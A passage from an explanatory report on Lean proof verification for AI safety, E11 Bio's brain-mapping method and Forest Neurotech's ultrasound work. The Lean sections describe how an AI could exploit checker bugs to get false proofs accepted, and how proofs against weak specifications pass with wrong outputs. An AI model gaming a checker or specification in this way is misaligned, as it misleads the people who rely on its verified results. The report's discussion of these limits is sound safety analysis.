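| 21 August | Kernel's test for whether something is a proposition | Selsam, with internal models | Nanoda accepted the false proof |
| 21 August | Memory management in Lean's runtime | Selsam, with internal models | Kernels built without that runtime were unaffected |

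The three August faults could be triggered only by a deliberately constructed input. According to the September notes for Lean (2026), they matter to people who check proofs from an untrusted source, not to those who check only their own work. Provable safety depends on checking such untrusted proofs. Tegmark and Omohundro are right that no AI can prove a falsehood, but an AI can find a fault in a checker and use it to get a false proof accepted.

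The developers responded by searching more broadly for weaknesses. Besides the two July fixes, the 10 August notes for Lean (2026) list four repairs to known or possible soundness bugs and six changes that add checks or tidy the code. In the notes on the Collatz fix for Lean (2026), the FRO also promised to invest in more testing and more independent checkers. Joachim Breitner, one of its engineers, has since developed another checker, and the planned `lake check` command should make rechecking routine. Anyone can rerun an old proof on a corrected kernel, so a bug found later need not leave earlier results in doubt.

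Checking a proof with several kernels is safer than using one, but the kernels' failures aren't fully independent. Nanoda and the official kernel accepted the same false proof in August, so multiplying their failure rates would make the pair look safer than it is. A smaller checker would also leave less room for mistakes. Tegmark and Omohundro point to Metamath, another proof system, whose verifier is 300 lines of Python, far shorter than Lean's kernel.

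Faults outside the kernel can also produce false theorems. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a very short "proof" that the security firm built after using GPT-5.6 to find a bug. Lean's logical definition of a text-handling function differed from the compiled version, and the proof used a command that, like bv_decide, trusts compiled code. The developers fixed the mismatch within five days. Even before the fix, the theorem's list of axioms showed that the proof relied on compiled code.

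### Proofs of the wrong statement

Even a perfect checker would confirm only the statement it was given. Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is a whole number greater than 2. In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who writes the Xena blog about Lean, gives a faulty version that allows a, b and c to be any natural numbers. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so a = b = c = 0 is a counterexample.

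Lean accepts this as a properly written statement, but a sound kernel will never accept a proof of it, so someone would probably notice the error. A statement that is true but weaker than its author intended is more dangerous, because the proof succeeds without revealing the mistake.

Software specifications have the same problem. Suppose an AI supplies a sorting program with a proof that "the output is sorted". A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, because an empty list has nothing out of order. The table shows what happens to the input 3, 1, 2 as the specification improves:

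| Specification | Wrong output that still meets it |
|---|---|
| The output is sorted | An empty list |
| It is also as long as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| It also contains only values from the input | 1, 1, 1 |
| It is sorted and contains each value exactly as often as the input does | None |

Even the last version leaves out speed. A program could meet it by trying every possible order until it found a sorted one. At a billion orders a second, sorting a list of 20 items could take 77 years.

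Readers of AI-written mathematics may assume that Lean has checked more than it has. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in around 38 of those 290, the code doesn't state or prove the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. Lean code is still useful evidence that a paper is correct, as long as someone reads what the code proves. Three of the papers have been retracted over a sign error, and none of the three came with Lean code.

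For some theorems, that reading is easy. Anthropic's AI produced its 13-million-line proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, according to Hales. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to pack spheres, has 500,000 lines and took people about 20 work-years. Nobody has to read those 13 million lines to trust Anthropic's result, because the theorem is short and the kernel checks the rest. Buzzard's own computer ran out of memory when he tried to compile the code, and he succeeded only after Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

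The classification of finite simple groups is much harder to read. It lists the building blocks of all finite groups, which describe symmetry mathematically. In 2026, the AI company Axiom announced a formal proof that used definitions from Tau Ceti, the AI-written library. The theorem's meaning depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including definitions of the 26 sporadic groups, which fit no general pattern. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully.

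He considers Axiom's proof the best evidence that the statement is right. If the definition of a sporadic group were wrong, the real group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false. But this reasoning doesn't rule out a definition that is too broad, because adding groups that don't belong would make the list easier to prove complete.

### From the proof to the running program

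A theorem about a program applies only to the code it describes, and only if the system running that code behaves as the proof assumes. For example, ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, in Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. A program that left the data unchanged at both steps would also satisfy that theorem, but lean-zip has other proofs about its compression methods.

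kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break it. The tester removed the proofs and documentation, so that a Claude agent wouldn't know the code was verified, and told the agent to look for bugs. In about 19 hours it ran more than 105 million tests. It found no memory faults in the verified code, an impressive result for software that does a job where such faults have been common for decades.

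The agent found two bugs elsewhere. The part of lean-zip that opens archive files had no theorems at all, and a tiny file that falsely declared an enormous size could crash it. The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that supports compiled Lean programs. The runtime could reserve too little memory for a very large request, and Lean's April 2026 release notes record a fix. A fuller specification could have exposed the archive bug, but no theorem about lean-zip's own code would have ruled out the runtime bug.

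AWS takes a different approach with Cedar, its language for rules about who may access what. Engineers prove properties of a model written in Lean, but the production code is a separate program in Rust. They run both on the same randomly generated inputs and look for differences. This lets AWS keep fast, conventional production code, though a rare difference could escape the tests. Lean-zip avoids that gap because it runs the verified code itself, but its guarantee depends on Lean's compiler and runtime being correct.

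ARIA wants to extend proofs down through compiled programs to the hardware, because attackers can exploit any layer below the verified one. This will take new theory as well as more proofs. Many processors have only long and sometimes ambiguous manuals describing their behaviour, so there is no precise specification to prove a program against.

### How much of this reaches AI itself

Secure software is the supporters' strongest example. In a DARPA project, systems that used seL4, a small verified operating-system core, withstood prolonged attacks by professional testers, including a system on a crewed helicopter. The problem was the amount of labor verification required. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a £20 million call for cybersecurity projects, estimates that verifying seL4 took 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code, or about 340 lines per person per year.

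AI has made such proofs much easier to produce, as lean-zip shows. ARIA also cites a 2025 benchmark in which general-purpose models produced verified programs for 27% of specifications in Lean and 82% in Dafny, a language with more automatic proof search. Models have improved a lot since then. Better-protected software would make it harder for people to steal powerful AI models and for AI systems to break into other computers, but it wouldn't stop every attack. ARIA estimates that only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from those that don't rely on phishing, other manipulation of people, or compromised suppliers.

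In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson (2024) accepts that verification improves software but doubts that it can guarantee much about the physical world. His example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool to check the lander's software for internal faults, but one analysis attributed only about 20% of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, and the tool did not address the rest.

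Dickson's harder case is a proof that a DNA sequence is harmless. He argues that this would require simulating a human body for years, whereas researchers in 2022 could simulate one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A commenter objected that supporters had proposed something narrower, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest machines that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That is far easier to specify, but it offers no protection against a new pathogen outside that set. A machine that made only approved sequences would be safer, but experts would still have to decide which sequences to approve, and the proof couldn't correct their mistakes.

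Dalrymple and colleagues answer the general objection by arguing that every safety method relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit. They add that an AI must predict the world well to carry out a dangerous plan reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But humans might not be able to read the AI's own model. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that a model of human behaviour could be both accurate and understandable, and suggest proving that a system is safe across a whole range of possible behaviour. Such a proof would rely less on predicting people correctly, but it would be harder to obtain, because many ordinary actions could cause harm if people reacted badly enough.

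Users also need to know that a proof describes the system they are using. Dickson points out that someone talking to a chatbot over the internet can't tell whether the company is running the version it verified. Tegmark and Omohundro would solve this with tamper-resistant hardware, while Ammann lists it among the programme's open problems.

The results of 2026 support each side on different points. In the discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's specific comments but expected AI to become much better at mathematics. It has, and proofs that would have taken people years can now take days. Dickson thought AI would help greatly against serious AI threats only once it reached superintelligence, if at all, which now looks too pessimistic for software security. But he also expected AI to help more with proofs than with models of the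 physical world, and the advances in Lean have done little to change that. They concern theorems and programs, while the leading AI systems are still neural networks that nobody can translate into verified code.

A gatekeeper could still check some of an AI system's actions, such as a change to a program that must preserve its access rules. It would be much less useful for an assistant that gives advice, because nobody has precisely defined harmful advice. The speaker in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, likes the idea of using AI to build verified software but says "it's not actually a substitute for working on AI safety". The evidence so far supports the hope of Convergent's founders that tools like Lean will make software more secure, but it gives much less reason to expect a proof that a general-purpose AI system is safe.

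ARIA's cybersecurity projects should show how resistant verified software is to AI-assisted attackers. Under the plan, each team has six weeks to build and verify a component, and then an independent team spends a week trying to break it. These rounds are due to continue until November 2027.

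## E11 Bio and Forest Neurotech: FROs that map and image the brain

Convergent also links its work in neuroscience to AI safety. E11 Bio, one of its first two FROs, is trying to make connectomes much cheaper. A connectome is a map of the connections between neurons (nerve cells) in all or part of a brain. Convergent Research's *E11 Bio* lists advancing AI safety as one use of these maps. Forest Neurotech, launched in 2023, built a small ultrasound device to observe activity in living human brains. Two of its three founders later co-founded Merge Labs, a private company, with Sam Altman of OpenAI.

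### Why brain maps cost so much

Researchers usually map the connections between neurons by cutting brain tissue into extremely thin slices and photographing each one with an electron microscope. Software then follows each neuron from slice to slice. The images are sharp but grey, and a neuron's thinnest branches look much like their neighbours. The software mistakenly splits some branches and joins others that belong to different cells, and a lost slice interrupts every branch that ran through it. People then have to find and correct these errors, a step called proofreading.

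*Combinatorial protein barcodes enable self-correcting neuron tracing with nanoscale molecular context* (Park, Sheridan and colleagues, 2025), E11's main scientific paper so far, gives an example from a recent map of a cubic millimetre of brain. The researchers who made the map had to reconstruct it in separate pieces because slices were lost. In the largest piece, finishing about 1,500 cells took more than a million human edits, or over 650 per cell.

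A whole mouse brain is about 500 times larger than that map. E11's chief executive, Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, adapted cost estimates from a report by the Wellcome Trust and set out the savings E11 hoped to make:

| Step | Cost with electron microscopes | Saving E11 expects |
|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $300 million | About 10-fold |
| Aligning images and tracing cells by software | $800 million | 10- to 100-fold for the tracing |
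| Human proofreading | $7–21 billion | Most of the cost |

Payne aims to cut the total cost at least a hundredfold. Even with the first two savings in full, that would require proofreading costs to fall by more than 99%.

### How PRISM traces a neuron

E11's method, PRISM, gives neurons distinguishable labels so that software can correct more of its own mistakes. Park and colleagues compare the problem to reading the London Underground map. In black and white, it is easy to follow the wrong line after a crossing, but in colour it is hard to go wrong. Earlier researchers made neurons produce fluorescent proteins of different colours, but according to E11 Bio (2025) this gave only a few hundred distinguishable hues. Labels made of RNA are far more varied, but they don't fill the whole cell, so they can't show its shape. PRISM uses proteins that do both jobs:

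1. Researchers inject a mixture of harmless viruses into a mouse's brain. Each virus carries the gene for one of 18 marker proteins, and each neuron takes up a random selection. The markers spread through the cell and into its finest branches. Each is either present or absent, so 18 markers allow 2¹⁸, or 262,144, combinations. A neuron's combination is its barcode.
2. They take a slice of the brain, embed it in a gel and make the gel swell to five times its original size in each direction. A light microscope can then show details that would normally be too small for it.
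3. They add antibodies that stick to a few of the markers and glow, photograph the tissue, strip the antibodies off with heat and repeat the process with other markers.
4. Software traces the neurons using both shape and barcode. It then looks for broken ends that lie near each other and rejoins those with similar barcodes.

The software is designed to err toward leaving fragments separate in its first attempt, because merging two neurons mixes their barcodes and makes the mistake harder to detect. If it breaks one neuron in two, both halves keep the right barcode and can be matched later.

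PRISM can identify particular molecules, which electron microscopes can't. In the same tissue, the team stained five proteins found at synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals to each other. The stains show where a synapse is and whether it excites or inhibits the receiving cell.

### What the pilot achieved

Park and colleagues tested PRISM on about 10 million cubic micrometres (0.01 cubic millimetres) of mouse hippocampus, a region important for memory. Recording the 18 markers and five synaptic proteins took 12 rounds of imaging. The volume contained 298 cell bodies. At least one marker was present in 146 of them, and 80% of those 146 had a barcode unique within the volume.

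With PRISM, software could follow a neuron about eight times as far before making an error as with a single colour. At the first tracing stage, the number of corrections needed fell from 1,466 to 690. Automatic proofreading improved the results further in the part of the volume where the team tested it. On one measure, errors from broken neurons fell from 0.144 to 0.057, while errors from wrongly joined ones rose from 0.010 to 0.029. The team also located about 9 million synapses, at a density similar to earlier estimates from electron microscopy.

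These are good results for a pilot, but they don't establish the hundredfold saving. The eightfold gain is over single-colour tracing in the same expanded tissue, not over electron microscopy, and it applies only to neurons that took up markers. About half did not, and a complete connectome must include every neuron. Halving the corrections is also much less than removing 99% of the cost of proofreading, although the automatic proofreading stage should reduce the work further.

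Barcodes will also repeat more often in larger volumes. The team's simulations predict about 100,000 different barcodes among a million labelled cells, or an average of ten cells per barcode. Repeats matter little when the software is rejoining ends a few micrometres apart, because two neighbours rarely have the same barcode, but they matter more when a large piece of tissue is missing and the software has to search a wider area for a match.

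Payne planned to increase both the imaged volume and the variety of barcodes roughly tenfold each year, and to have a whole mouse connectome by the end of 2029. At that rate, E11 would just about get from the pilot to a whole mouse brain in five years, and would have reached about one cubic millimetre by now. E11 Bio's *PRISM Technology* still directs users to the September 2025 preprint, which suggests that the project is behind schedule. Payne also estimates that storing the raw images of one mouse brain in the cloud would cost more than $1 billion, so software would have to compress the images as the microscopes produce them.

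E11 has nevertheless made its software, images and traced neurons public, and universities and nonprofits can order the DNA for the markers from the nonprofit distributor Addgene. A laboratory could use PRISM to compare small circuits in healthy and diseased mice without waiting for a whole-brain map. The number of laboratories that do this will be a better test of E11 as an FRO than whether it meets the 2029 date.

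Someone else will probably have to pay for the whole map. In a December 2025 podcast interview with Patel, *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, Marblestone said that collecting the data would cost hundreds of millions of dollars even with better technology. He mentioned private companies and NSF's new programme for independent labs as possible sources of funding. He hopes a mouse connectome will cost $10–30 million once the equipment and methods exist. A human brain is about a thousand times larger, so mapping one at the same rate would cost $10–30 billion.

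### How a brain map might help with AI safety

Marblestone used to work on neuroscience at Google DeepMind. In a 2016 paper with Greg Wayne and Konrad Kording, he proposed that evolution had given the brain many specialized cost functions. In AI, a cost function is the score that training tries to improve. Language models are first trained on a simple one, based on how well they predict the next word. On this view, the brain's many cost functions train different parts of the cortex in whatever an animal of that species needs to learn.

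In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone combines this idea with a theory by Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex, starts out knowing little and builds a model of the world from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is mostly fixed at birth and supplies the rewards and instincts that direct the learning.

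The theory has to explain how fixed circuits can respond to ideas that didn't exist when those circuits evolved. In Marblestone's example from the interview, the steering subsystem makes a person flinch when something small and dark, such as a spider, rushes towards them. Other circuits, which Byrnes calls Thought Assessors, learn to predict the flinch from what the cortex represents just before it. Since the cortex has a general concept of spiders, hearing that there is one on your back can eventually trigger the same response. Inborn responses to friendliness or status could become attached to concepts such as "colleague" or "respected scientist" in the same way.

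Byrnes expects AI developers to eventually build systems that learn continuously, as brains do. Such a system would need its own steering subsystem, and a badly designed one could make it both capable and selfish. If researchers knew how human brain circuits make people want to help each other, they might be able to design rewards that give an AI the same motivation. Marblestone suggests comparing these circuits in related species with different social instincts, which is one reason he wants connectomes of several mammals.

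Some evidence supports this division of the brain. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, as one would expect if evolution had put detailed instructions there. The fruit fly, whose whole brain researchers have mapped, has about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron instead of a single general reward signal. Neither finding directly tests the idea of Thought Assessors in mammals, and Marblestone calls the theory "far from validated in its details".

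Payne's roadmap cites *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 report by Patrick Mineault and colleagues on how neuroscience could make AI safer, to support its claim about safety. But in the same sentence Payne also offers "blueprints for powerful brain-inspired AI systems". Knowing how the brain learns so efficiently could help people build more powerful AI as well as safer AI, and E11 can't restrict an open dataset to safety research.

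### Objections to the safety argument

Patel doubted that a wiring map would explain much, because engineers can read every number inside a language model and still can't say why it is intelligent. Marblestone replied that they do understand the model in one useful way, because they know its architecture, training data and cost function. When Patel pointed out that they know these things because they built it, Marblestone argued that a connectome would at least rule out many theories of the brain. For example, it could show how many kinds of reward signal exist, or whether the front of the cortex connects to hearing the same way it connects to vision. Answering such questions one experiment at a time would take far longer.

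That reply is convincing but incomplete. A map could show which circuits send teaching signals and where the signals go, but not what triggers them. To learn that, researchers have to record activity in living animals and match it to the wiring. Marblestone accepts this and also acknowledges that a PRISM map would not directly measure the strength of each connection. Meridial, one of Convergent's new British FROs, is working on maps of connections in living brains.

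The argument also depends on what kind of AI people build. Marblestone writes that if large language models can become generally intelligent without brain-like learning, Byrnes's theory has little to offer AI safety. According to Shapira's *The Man Who Might SOLVE AI Alignment*, Byrnes expects language models to stop improving before they become truly dangerous. Their progress in mathematics during 2026 makes that harder to believe but doesn't disprove it.

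Marblestone has also suggested training today's neural networks both to label a picture and to predict the brain activity of a person looking at it. This might lead a network to represent the world more as people do, and make it harder to fool with subtly altered images. The training would require brain recordings from a great many people, which a connectome doesn't provide but a cheap, portable scanner might.

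Timing is the hardest objection to answer. Marblestone conceded that brain mapping is "not super practical and relevant" if AI transforms the world within a few years, as the forecast *AI 2027* predicts. His own guess was closer to ten years. He thought a concerted programme costing up to a few billion dollars could produce useful results in that time, and pointed out that companies are spending trillions on AI hardware. Even if E11 finished a mouse connectome in 2029, researchers would still have to interpret it, extend the work to human social instincts and turn the results into a training method.

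The safety case for E11 therefore depends on powerful AI coming fairly late and learning somewhat as brains do. Even then, Marblestone warns, a method that works in humans might not work for a superintelligence. Human steering circuits also produce cruelty and a desire for power, so AI designers would have to work out which parts to copy. A donor could reasonably fund a small part of this research as insurance. The case for E11's tools in medicine and basic neuroscience is much stronger because it doesn't depend on any forecast about AI.

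### What Forest Neurotech built

Blood flow increases around active neurons. Functional ultrasound detects this increase by sending rapid pulses of sound into the brain and measuring the echoes from moving blood. *Applications of functional ultrasound brain-computer interfaces in neurological diseases* (Zhang, 2026) puts its resolution at about 100 micrometres. Blood flow lags behind neural activity, so ultrasound can't follow changes that take less than about one or two seconds. Implanted electrodes pick up neurons' electrical signals directly, but only from nearby cells.

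The skull blocks much of the ultrasound. Mineault (2026), in *Functional ultrasound imaging from scratch*, reports that researchers have used the method on people during brain surgery and on a patient whose skull repair included a window that lets ultrasound through. Mineault thinks functional ultrasound could eventually be cheaper and ten times sharper than functional MRI, which also tracks blood flow.

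Sumner Norman, Tyson Aflalo and Will Biederman founded Forest to develop this technology, building on research at the California Institute of Technology. Eric Schmidt pledged $14 million in 2024. Forest made a five-year agreement with Butterfly Network, which puts ultrasound scanners on chips, instead of designing its own chip. AuntMinnie's *Butterfly Network enters agreement with Forest Neurotech* reports that Butterfly would receive $20 million for licences, chips, services and reaching agreed milestones. That is as much as the smallest FROs usually spend in total. The agreement gave Forest a working chip quickly but left its device dependent on Butterfly's proprietary technology.

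Forest Neurotech's scanner, Forest 1, is smaller than a car's key fob and can both image the brain and stimulate it with ultrasound. By autumn 2025, Convergent credited Forest with the first functional imaging of a human brain using ultrasound on a chip. According to BCI Intel's directory entry *Forest Neurotech Forest1*, ARIA provided £6.5 million for a British safety trial that began in March 2025. The trial is due to involve 30 patients over three and a half years, including some who are missing part of their skull.

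### From Forest to Merge Labs

Merge Labs publicly launched on 15 January 2026 with $252 million in funding. Norman and Aflalo co-founded it with Altman, the Caltech engineer Mikhail Shapiro, and Alex Blania and Sandro Herbig of Tools for Humanity, which Altman also co-founded. In an interview for Core Memory's *OpenAI and Sam Altman Back A Bold New Take*, the founders said they wanted to connect brains to computers without implanting devices in brain tissue. The interviewer had introduced Norman to Altman around September 2024, less than a year after Forest launched, when Norman was considering a start-up to develop the technology further.

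OpenAI's *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026) confirms that OpenAI invested in Merge and will work with it on AI models for science. It describes Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as a co-founder "in a personal capacity". OpenAI did not disclose its share. *OpenAI invests in Sam Altman's brain computer interface startup Merge Labs* cites an unnamed source who confirmed that OpenAI made the largest investment, at a valuation of $850 million.

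People clearly moved from Forest to Merge, but it is less clear what technology went with them. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Merge began as an internal project at Forest, while Core Memory traces much of Merge's early technology to Shapiro's laboratory at Caltech. Merge aims to introduce proteins into neurons that would make their activity easier to detect with ultrasound, whereas Forest 1 measures blood flow. The founders did not tell Core Memory of any licence, payment or shares that Forest received, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention Forest.

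Convergent still listed the nonprofit Forest among its FROs in April 2026, but doesn't seem to have explained who would lead it or whether it would build more scanners. Convergent Research's *Forest Neurotech* still says Forest will share its "ever-growing toolbox" with neuroscientists and doctors.

Convergent doesn't count a spin-out as a failure, as long as academics and nonprofits can still use the technology for research for free. Merge also has far more money than Forest did for solving problems such as getting proteins safely into human neurons. But donors funded Forest to create a public good, and they could have left developing a private product to investors.

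Forest's record is weaker than E11's on that test. Anyone can download E11's data and software, but there is little public evidence that laboratories outside Forest's own collaborations had a scanner they could use before Merge began. Forest built a device, demonstrated it in people and helped to start a clinical trial. It also invited researchers to express interest in using Forest 1, but Forest Neurotech's *Ultrasound Technology* offers them only a specification sheet as a first step.

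Other groups are now developing similar technology. In June 2026 Aleph released the code and data behind a detailed ultrasound image of blood vessels in a living human brain, taken through the intact skull. In October Constantin (2026) reported in *‘The pieces are finally in place’* that Bridge Neurotech had raised $13.5 million and would license Butterfly's chips for a brain interface that needs no surgery. Forest may have encouraged such work by showing what the chips could do, but it would have a stronger claim to have produced a public good if other researchers could build on its software and data. The British trial is due to run until about September 2028, and Forest could still provide some of that benefit by publishing the results in full.
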